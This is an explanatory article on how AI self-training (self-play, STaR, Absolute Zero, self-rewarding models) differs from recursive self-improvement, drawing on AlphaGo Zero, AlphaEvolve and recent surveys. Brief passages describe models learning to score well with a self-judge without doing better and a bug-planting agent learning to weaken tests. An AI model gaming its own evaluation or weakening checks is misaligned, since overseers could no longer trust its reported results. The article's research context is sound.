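# Self-training and recursive self-improvement in AI: how the two differ

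## Two ways an AI system can contribute to its own improvement

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can contribute to its own improvement in two ways. In self-training, also called bootstrapped or self-taught learning, a system improves by practising on games, answers or problems that it generates itself, while the training procedure stays as people designed it. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help to improve the procedure, code and research that produce the next AI system, so a gain in one round may make the next round more productive. Self-training has been ordinary practice for years. How much RSI exists today, and how far it could go without people, is still disputed.

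Two systems from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, illustrate the difference. One, from 2017, plays the board game Go, and the other, from 2025, writes computer code.

### A Go program and a coding agent

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a program that started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The program's neural network was a large mathematical function whose output depended on many adjustable numbers. The training procedure used finished games to adjust these numbers so that the network became better at predicting moves and the eventual winner. The rules of Go, the search algorithm that looks ahead from a position, and the training procedure stayed fixed. People at DeepMind had designed the search algorithm and the training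 procedure, and the program could not alter either.

The same account also describes how AlphaGo's makers got better at building Go programs, separately from the program itself getting better at Go. Earlier versions used two neural networks, some hand-made features of the board and fast random games to guess who would win from a position. For AlphaGo Zero, the researchers replaced all this with a single network that takes only the stones as input. Silver and Hassabis credit the "algorithmic change" with making the system much more powerful and efficient.

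The second system, introduced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), does the kind of work that the Go researchers did by hand. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent built on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A human programmer writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. The language models then propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into a pool that the next round of changes starts from.

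One of AlphaEvolve's early targets was a kernel, a low-level routine that does heavy arithmetic, in the software that trains Gemini. The agent found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it shortened the training of their successors.

Here the search changed part of the machinery for making models, while the Gemini models, the evaluator and the method of keeping and varying the best programs stayed the same. The models wrote the new code, but people chose the kernel as a target and decided what would count as better. This division of work is usual with AlphaEvolve. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator in its mathematical work too.

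A 1% saving is small: a hundred-day training run would finish only one day earlier, and the resulting model would be no more capable, nor obviously better at finding the next faster kernel. Still, the practice has spread. By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of its next AI chips. The company is describing its own product, but the descriptions are specific enough to show that AI-written improvements to AI infrastructure have become routine engineering in at least one company.

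### Models, signals and procedures

The adjustable numbers in a neural network are its weights, and a model is the network with its weights in place. Training sets the weights, using a training signal to determine which outputs to make more likely. Large language models get their first training signal from human writing, and training adjusts their weights until they are good at predicting the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a reward. The system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This idea has roots in psychology (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). For AlphaGo Zero, the reward came from winning or losing.

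It matters whether the score comes from a verifier or a judge. A verifier checks an output without relying on a model's judgment. For example, the rules of Go determine who won, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a test run shows whether a program gives the right output. A judge is a model that scores outputs with no guarantee of being right, such as a language model instructed to grade essays. Sometimes the judge is the model being trained, and it may well give its own mistakes high scores. Verifiers also differ in strength, since a program can pass every test written for it and still be wrong, while a valid formal proof is certain to be valid.

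A language model by itself takes in text and outputs text. It becomes an agent when a programmer puts it in a loop where it can use tools, run code, look at the results and choose its next step. The prompts, tools, memory and code around the model are called the scaffold, or harness. The scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent with the right permissions can edit it, which may improve the agent's performance without changing the model's weights.

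"Improvement procedure" is the widest of these terms. It covers everything that turns one AI system into a better one: the learning algorithm, the architecture (the layout of the network), the supply of data, the code, the experiments, and the choice of research questions. AlphaEvolve's kernel was one small part of Gemini's improvement procedure. AlphaGo's included the researchers who decided that one network would do better than two.

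### Where the line runs

In self-training, a model supplies some of the data, problems or rewards used to train it, while the improvement procedure stays fixed. Recursive self-improvement requires AI systems to change the improvement procedure itself, in a way that increases the capacity to make further improvements.

AlphaGo Zero is clearly an example of self-training. AlphaEvolve did change an improvement procedure, but it is harder to show that the change led to a better improver, because more efficient training is only a first step towards one. Wen (2026) warns in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. In one industrial example, engineers trained a model on successive batches of preference data. The model kept the behaviours it had learned, but the pipeline accumulated no knowledge about how to run the next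 batch better. The researchers who diagnosed the problem named it "scientific amnesia".

Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to AI that merely speeds up AI research. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) instead distinguishes three degrees, which are improvements that vanish at the end of a task, improvements that persist into later tasks, and changes to the procedures that generate and approve later updates. AlphaGo Zero's training belongs to the second.

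Companies have nonetheless begun to make rules for the loop in which a model helps build its successors. Anthropic will wait two weeks before it uses any new advanced model this way, to limit how fast models can improve themselves, the Greek daily Ta Nea reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed 60 to 90 days. The wait applies to using models in the improvement procedure, which is the part that matters for recursion.

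### Why the two are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion comes from wording. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go using a method that DeepMind's researchers designed and that stayed the same throughout training. Yet Quanta Magazine's 2017 article about it was headlined *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*.

The research literature has the same problem on a much larger scale. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complain that a single family of terms hides very different ambitions. Their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, was published in July under the same main title as Wen's. Papers describe models that self-refine, self-correct, self-reward, self-play, self-distill, self-train, self-evolve and self-verify. These words can refer to a chatbot rereading its draft, a model training on its own correct answers, an agent rewriting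 its own code, or a system that carries out AI research. A reader who knows only that a system "self-evolves" cannot tell whether anything has changed in how AI systems are made.

Chen, Wang and Qu therefore sort the papers by what the system improves:

| What the work is about | Typical examples | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour while in use | Revising answers, adjusting weights for one query, editing the scaffold | 393 |
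| The model, through training | Learning from self-made data or rewards, self-play | 340 |
| The evaluator | Better judges and verifiers | 318 |
| AI research itself | Automated experiments, discovery of algorithms | 139 |
| Theory, limits and safety | Conditions under which improvement can continue | 60 |

Their second question is who checks the improvement. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may check changes while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy, or the system may generate, check and apply its changes without human review. Combining the two questions, they conclude that nearly all of the 1,250 papers study what they call bounded self-refinement, or improvement against a fixed, external standard. In most of this work, an automatic signal guides the loop and people audit the results. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which a system also modifies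 the criteria or machinery of improvement, is rare in every category.

In that finding, "bounded" describes the standard, not the thing that improves. AlphaEvolve's search for a faster kernel counts as bounded because it ran against a fixed evaluator, yet it altered the procedure that makes Gemini. Chen, Wang and Qu call AlphaEvolve "the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development". Their result therefore doesn't mean that hardly anyone works on using AI to build AI. They still use the old vocabulary when they describe training on self-generated data and rewards as "the technical heart of RSI as currently practiced", although in most such work people fix the procedure in advance.

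The counts are rough as well. The collection is a sample with a cap on the number of papers per search, which favours recent and busy topics, and 74% of the papers date from 2026. Most of the sorting used keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts, and one person made corrections. The collection can include work inside the leading AI companies only if they publish it, yet those companies are probably the most likely places to find AI systems changing the improvement procedure. The figures are therefore decent evidence about what researchers publish, but they reveal little about the most advanced practice.

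Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that self-improving computer systems, including reinforcement learning, have existed for decades. He considers systems that could autonomously do the research behind more powerful successors a far greater challenge, and dismisses as "nonsense" the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. Even someone who disagrees with his forecast can accept the distinction, because a long record of success in self-training does not settle whether an AI system can take over the researchers' work. The word "self" is also ambiguous, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly it refers to. In the case of AlphaEvolve, it could mean the agent, the Gemini models inside it, or Google as a whole, including its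 staff and chips.

### Why the difference matters to a forecaster

A self-training result is evidence of what a fixed procedure can reach. AlphaGo Zero's victory showed how far self-play could go in Go, but not when anyone would find a better method. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out that such gains can be large, accumulate over rounds and recur when researchers rerun the loop, all without any change in the improver. Recursion would change the rate at which procedures improve. Suppose a company takes twelve months to produce each new generation of models, and each generation improves on the last by the same amount. If the interval stays at twelve months, the old trend is a fair guide. If each generation shortens the following interval by a tenth, the next two take 10.8 and 9.7 months, and a forecaster who extends the old trend falls further behind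 each time. This is why a recent estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, drew strong reactions. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics replied that the company's spending on computing power had been growing even faster, and that a doubling due to spending would be much weaker evidence of recursion than one due to the models' own work.

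## How self-play and self-taught learning work

Most self-training methods repeat the same cycle. The model generates something, such as a game, a worked answer or a new problem. A verifier or a judge checks the result. The training program then selects the outputs worth learning from, or gives higher-scoring outputs more influence, and updates the model's weights to make those outputs more likely. The updated model starts the next round.

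The model learns from the cycle only if one of these steps adds information. A model trained only on its own typical output would, on average, stay the same, since it already produces that output. AlphaGo Zero adds information by looking ahead in the game before each move. Other systems discard attempts that fail a test, or give the model the answer. Self-training methods differ largely in how they add information and in how much people still have to supply the problems and checks.

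### AlphaGo Zero: learning from search

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs both a probability for every legal move and a number that estimates whether the player to move will win. The probabilities serve as an initial guess about what to play.

Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations by simulating them. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the search made 1,600 simulations per move in the three-day training run, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and, at every position s along the way, picks the move a with the highest value of

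Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move. P is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried it, N(s) counts the tries of all moves from that position, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. At first the search mostly tries the moves that the network rates highly. As the tries add up, the right-hand term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the averages for all the moves that led there.

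When the search ends, the share of tries that went to each move gives a second set of move probabilities. These are usually much better than the network's initial probabilities because the search examines positions that could follow each move. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Their strongest network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves from its initial probabilities alone and 5,185 when it used search.

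Training moves some of that advantage into the network. For each stored position, the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, a number that measures how wrong the network was:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game: +1 if the player to move at that position went on to win, −1 if that player lost.
- v is the network's estimate of z.
- πₐ is the search's probability for move a.
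- pₐ is the network's own probability for move a, and the sum Σₐ runs over all moves.
- θ stands for the network's weights and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. The constant c, set at 0.0001, makes large weights slightly costly, which discourages the network from memorising quirks of particular games.

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the search gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The network also estimates v at 0.2, a slight edge for the player to move, who goes on to lose the game. The error in that estimate adds (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 to the training loss. The difference in move probabilities adds 1.19, which would fall to 0.64 if the network matched the search exactly. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the network towards a higher probability for the second move and a lower v for the position. The next search starts from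 these better probabilities and evaluations, so it can find better moves again.

In each round, the best version so far played 25,000 games against itself. A newly trained version replaced it only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against it. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which it later beat 100 to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had first learned from human games and had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

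Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate expert human players. This network was better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Matching human experts and winning at Go were somewhat different goals, and only self-play trained the network directly to win.

People still gave the program the exact rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to the grid of the board, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Silver and colleagues also trained four network designs on the same set of games. A newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two older networks into one added roughly another 600. Those gains came from the researchers' work on the improvement procedure.

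### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same scheme, which they called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). It combines a slow expert, usually a tree search, with a fast apprentice, usually a neural network. The expert finds good moves for a set of positions, and the apprentice learns to imitate them. The improved apprentice then guides the expert.

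They tested this on Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A network trained on the search's moves played about as well as the search without looking ahead, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When this network guided the search, the search beat its unguided version in 97% of games. Guidance made the search take twice as long, but the extra time could explain little of the improvement, because doubling the unguided search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training.

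Anthony and colleagues also explain that the gap between the apprentice and the expert it guides limits how much the apprentice can improve in each round, and that the quality of the imitation determines how much of that gap it closes. If looking ahead no longer finds better moves than the apprentice picks without it, there is nothing left to imitate. Progress also stops if the network is too small to learn the better moves that the search finds.

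AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, showed that expert iteration does not depend on Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that relied on special features of Go, such as its use of rotated positions. They also allowed for draws and continually updated a single network instead of holding a qualifying match between new and old versions. They then trained a separate copy for each of three games, with nearly identical settings.

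In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games while 64 newer ones trained the network. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and in Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from focusing its search on the most promising positions.

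People later cited the speed of these runs as evidence in arguments about how suddenly AI might advance. But AlphaZero learned three games because people had made the algorithm more general. Board games also suit self-play unusually well, because the rules determine every result without extra work and the program can simulate any line of play exactly.

### STaR: learning from answers that come out right

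Reasoning in ordinary language has no fixed rules for scoring a finished argument. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method that avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. Models often do better when they write out their working step by step, but collecting thousands of human-written examples is expensive. STaR starts with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions that have answers but no working, and the model writes the missing working.

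For example, a training set might contain just two sums, 41 + 26 and 27 + 35, with the answers 67 and 62. The model sees a few worked examples and then attempts both sums.

For 41 + 26, the model writes that 1 + 6 is 7 and 4 + 2 is 6, and answers 67. This matches the known answer, so the program keeps the question, working and answer as a training example. For 27 + 35, the model writes that 7 + 5 is 12 and puts down the 2, but does not carry the 1. It then adds 2 + 3 to get 5 and answers 52, which is wrong, so the program discards the working.

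The program now poses the failed sum again, with the correct answer, 62, in the prompt as a hint. This time the model carries the 1 and gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Because this working ends in 62, the program keeps it, but deletes the hint from the stored example, as if the model had solved the sum unaided. It then fine-tunes the original model, which means continuing its training on this small, specialised set of examples. The resulting model attempts all the questions again in the next round. Each round's training starts from the original model, to keep it from fitting too closely to its own earlier output.

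The hints solve a common problem in self-training, which is that a model has nothing to imitate on questions it always fails. Without hints, a model trained with STaR learns only from questions it already gets right, and it stops improving when it can't solve any new ones. Given the answer, the model can work backwards, so hard questions enter the training set too.

In mathematical terms, Zelikman and colleagues treat STaR as an approximate form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity to maximise is

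J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the known answer to question i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and 1(...) equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. E stands for the average over the different workings that the model might write. When training adjusts the weights to raise J, an attempt that scored 0 contributes nothing to the adjustment. Discarding wrong attempts has the same effect.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. One round of training raised its accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, it correctly answered 89.5% of addition problems using numbers of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained to give answers without writing out the steps.

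STaR's main result was on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-J scored 36.6% when shown only some worked examples and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. The higher score nearly matched the 73.0% that a version of GPT-3, about 30 times larger, reached after training on the answers alone. On school mathematics problems, accuracy nearly doubled, from 5.8% to 10.7%, but it remained low.

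Comparing answers with the known ones checks only the model's conclusions, not its reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a fifth of pure guesses pass, and the reasoning attached to them enters the training set as if it were sound. Zelikman and colleagues found that the model justified some correct answers with statements that were merely related to the topic. Sampling more varied attempts made the problem worse because more bad reasoning reached the correct answer by chance. The starting model also needs some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve this way even in arithmetic.

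### Absolute Zero: one model sets and solves the problems

In STaR, the model writes its own reasoning, but people still write the questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for human-written questions and answers for problems involving short computer programs. A single language model acts as both a proposer, which invents problems, and a solver, which attempts them. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, checks the problems and the solutions.

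Every problem is built from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Say the program adds up the squares of a list of numbers, the input is [1, 2, 3] and the output is 14. The proposer can turn such material into three kinds of problem:

- **Deduction**: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction**: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. The list [3, 2, 1] would count as correct, because it also gives 14.
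- **Induction**: given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The interpreter tests it on pairs that the solver has not seen.

The proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model can therefore pose problems it cannot yet solve and still have its answers checked reliably. The interpreter rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs on two runs.

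The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with further penalties for wrong or badly formatted responses. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver fares over several attempts at the problem. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, then

proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

The solver learns nothing new from a problem it always gets right, and has no success to reinforce on one it always gets wrong. The formula gives the proposer no reward for either kind. Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems that the solver barely manages. With eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.5 for a problem solved four times and 0.875 for one solved only once.

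Luck pulls the best difficulty back towards the middle. If the solver has only a 2% chance on each attempt, it will probably fail all eight times, and the proposer gets nothing. More generally, for a problem that the solver has a chance q of solving on each of n independent attempts, the proposer can expect a reward of

(1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's expected reward is 0.13 when the solver's chance of success, q, is 0.02. The reward peaks at about 0.65 when q is 0.26 and falls to 0.50 when q is 0.5. The proposer therefore does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. More attempts per problem would shift the peak towards harder problems.

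Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single trivial program that returned its input. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models, and tested them on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table compares the most successful seven-billion-weight version with the model it started from, an ordinary version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, and three rivals. The rivals, CodeR1, Open-Reasoner-Zero and PRIME-Zero, were trained by reinforcement learning on problems collected by people.

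| Model | Problems collected by people | Coding average | Mathematics average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the starting model | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000, coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000, mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
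| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Self-play gave the best overall average, 1.8 points above the nearest rival. The model's 15-point gain in mathematics is more striking, because it had practised only on code. However, rivals that trained on mathematics were still better at it, and the lead in coding was only 0.3 points. The rivals also started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. It supports the claim that self-made problems can replace human-made ones at this scale, but is weaker evidence that they are better.

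The gains depended heavily on the starting model. The overall gain was 5.7 points for a model with three billion weights, 10.2 for seven billion and over 13 for fourteen billion. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta that began with much lower scores, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human problems. "Zero data" refers only to the self-play stage, which built on what all these models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code.

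Zhao and colleagues tested how much training the proposer contributed, using a less specialised version of Qwen2.5. The full method raised the model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver still raised it to 45.4, so learning to pose better problems accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Removing one of the three kinds of problem, which people had designed, lowered the score by 3 points. At least in this experiment, the model's control over its own curriculum mattered less than the kinds of problem the researchers had chosen.

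R-Zero, another system from 2025, splits the roles between two copies of a model. A Challenger writes questions, and a Solver answers each of them several times. No interpreter checks the answers, so the Solver's most common answer is treated as correct, even when it is wrong. The Challenger's reward is highest when about half of the Solver's answers agree with that majority, and falls to zero when they all do. Half makes sense as a target because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when both are equally likely, which gives training the most to compare. The two copies train in turn. The Challenger learns to find the Solver's current limits, and the Solver then trains on the Challenger's questions.

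### When the model supplies the judgment

R-Zero's majority vote is closer to a judge than to a verifier. Many tasks have few alternatives to a judge, because no program can test whether a letter of advice or a summary is good. Chen, Wang and Qu rank checks from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's unaided opinion of itself, and find that demonstrated self-improvement weakens in the same order. Three methods show what a model can still do with weaker checks.

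SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with a set of questions and answers written by people. The current model answers the same questions, and training then produces a new version that raises the probability of the human answers relative to the old version's answers. The new version thus learns to distinguish human answers from its predecessor's and to write more like people. It then generates the answers for the next round. The method is a form of self-play because the model's opponent is its own previous version, whereas in AlphaGo Zero's training games a single version played both sides. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, the training signal disappears, so SPIN can extract more from a fixed set of human examples but has no obvious way to surpass them.

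Self-rewarding language models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues described the same year, no longer use human answers as the standard. After some initial training on human examples, the model writes several answers to each new prompt, then grades them on a five-point scale by following a fixed instruction. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. Because the same weights are used for both tasks, each round changes how the model writes and how it grades. If its grading improves, it can supply a better training signal in the next round, which closely resembles recursive self-improvement. But people wrote the grading instruction, chose the scale and fixed the training rule, and nothing outside the model confirms that its grading has improved. Zhao and colleagues chose a Python interpreter over a learned judge partly because a model can learn to get higher scores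 from such a judge without doing the task better.

On-policy self-distillation needs no grades. Distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each next word. Here the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as the correct answer or an error message from a failed attempt. "On-policy" means that the two are compared on text the student has written. Suppose the student, adding 27 and 35, has just written "2 + 3". The copy that has the answer, 62, will give a high probability to "+ 1" as the next step, and training moves the student towards that. STaR's hint works on a similar principle, but STaR keeps or discards a whole piece of working, whereas self-distillation can correct the exact step that went wrong, so each attempt provides a much richer training signal. The method depends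 on the model using the extra information well, which is not guaranteed. It has become popular enough for Chen, Wang and Qu to give self-distillation its own heading in their survey of training methods.

In each of these methods, the same weights perform better with a temporary advantage, and training aims to make the model perform as well without it. For AlphaGo Zero, the advantage was time to search. For a self-distilling model, it is seeing the answer. A self-rewarding model's only advantage is that judging an answer may be easier than writing one.

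### Self-play for software agents

Self-play can extend beyond small programs to software engineering, where engineers have to find and fix faults in projects with thousands of files. One way is to have an agent damage working software and then repair it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applied this idea to real projects, without bug reports or tests selected by people. Planting bugs produces problems with checkable solutions, but an agent that learns to do it well, and to weaken the tests that would expose the bugs, has also learned something an attacker could use.

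Repair tasks pose the same difficulty that STaR used hints to address. The reward is usually all or nothing, and current methods often train the model by comparing several attempts at the same task and making those that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This can happen much of the time on hard repairs, even though the agent may have spent a long time reading and running code in each attempt.

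*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a Teacher to the cycle. An Injector plants faults in software and a Student tries to repair them. Verified results from the Teacher help identify tasks the current Student can learn from, and that information also guides the Injector's training so that later faults suit the Student better. After two rounds, starting from 101 seed issues, a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion weights improved from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding repair tasks, and from 11.0% to 17.2% on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests command-line work and was not used in training.

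At roughly the same budget, a Student trained by ordinary self-play, without the Teacher, finished 2.6 points lower on SWE-bench Pro and 4.1 points lower on TerminalBench. Self-play alone therefore accounted for gains of only 1.4 and 2.1 points, about a third of the total. To the extent that the Teacher has knowledge the Student lacks, the method is partly ordinary teaching. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue or level off. Progress on software in these experiments has so far been modest compared with the progress from random moves to superhuman play in Go, even though tests provide a fairly objective check.

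The methods differ in how much they leave to the model, but in each of them people settled the rules of the cycle before it began:

| Method | Who supplies the problems | What supplies the check | What training updates | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | The program, through its own games | The rules of the game, with search as a guide to better moves | One network | Rules, search algorithm, network design, loss |
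| STaR | People | Known answers | A language model, restarted from the original each round | Questions, answers, first worked examples, use of hints |
| SPIN | People | Human answers as the standard | A language model | Human examples, training rule |
| Self-rewarding models | Mostly the model, after human examples | The model as judge | Writer and judge, which share weights | Grading instruction, scale, training rule |
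| Absolute Zero | The model as proposer | A Python interpreter | One model in both roles | Three kinds of problem, both rewards, program filters |
| R-Zero | The Challenger | The Solver's majority answer | Challenger and Solver | Both rewards, order of training |
| On-policy self-distillation | Usually people | The same model with extra information | The model without that information | What the extra information is, training rule |
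| SWE-growth | The Injector, from 101 seed issues | Pass-or-fail results of repairs | Student and Injector | Seed issues, the Teacher's role, rules for choosing tasks |

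## What limits learning from self-generated data

Gains from a fixed self-training procedure tend to level off. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this an empirical consensus, and adds that models which revise their own text usually stop improving after a few revisions. The plateau has several possible causes, some easier to remove than others. A model may never produce the solutions it would need to learn from. The check on its answers may accept wrong ones. Training can also make a model worse even when the check is accurate.

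### Having something to select

Training on selected attempts can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

so the training program will probably have a correct solution to learn from. With only eight attempts, the chance falls to 15%. If the model never solves the problem, more attempts don't help, and a very small chance is nearly as bad. At one in a million per attempt, 100 attempts have about a one-in-10,000 chance of a single success. STaR's hints and AlphaGo Zero's search make good outputs more likely during practice than the model could manage unaided.

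Training that only selects among a language model's own answers may make the model more reliable at what it could already do without giving it new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of what the model can do at all. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The main mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and further tests covered programming and problems with images.

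The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model beat its trained version by about 9% when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Training apparently made the model produce its already common solutions more often and stop producing some rarer ones.

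With 128 attempts, a model could easily guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the working for some of the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound piece of working for 24 out of 25 problems from a school mathematics set, and for five out of six from a harder competition set. These samples are small, but the programming tests showed the same pattern, and a model is very unlikely to pass a whole set of program tests by luck.

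A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat the base model at every number of attempts tested. A model of that size could therefore be more capable than the base model, but reinforcement learning had not produced the extra ability.

ProRL, a 2025 paper from researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained a small model for much longer, on a wider mix of tasks, and reported that it could solve some problems on which the base model always failed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities, in this case by using a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems.

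These positions are partly compatible. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake the base model. When they raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher in the end.

Reliability is also hard to distinguish from ability on long problems. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely to count as an ability. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem 35% of the time. The base model could already do every step sometimes, but it had almost no chance of producing a complete solution in any realistic number of attempts.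 Yue and colleagues have good evidence that ordinary training runs mostly improve reliability, but this doesn't establish a limit on what a model could learn from a better sequence of problems.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Selection is useful when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. A self-training loop uses this difference to filter many attempts of mixed quality down to a smaller set of mostly good ones.

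The check does not have to be perfect. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and the check accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The share of right answers among those accepted is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

which is higher than p whenever a is greater than b. If the model is right 30% of the time and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, 79% of the selected answers are right. If the check accepts half of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 44%. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, it might as well choose at random, and the figure stays at 30%.

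However, b can rise during training. Training makes every accepted output more likely, including accepted mistakes, so the model gradually makes more of the kinds of mistakes the check misses. How serious this becomes depends on the check.

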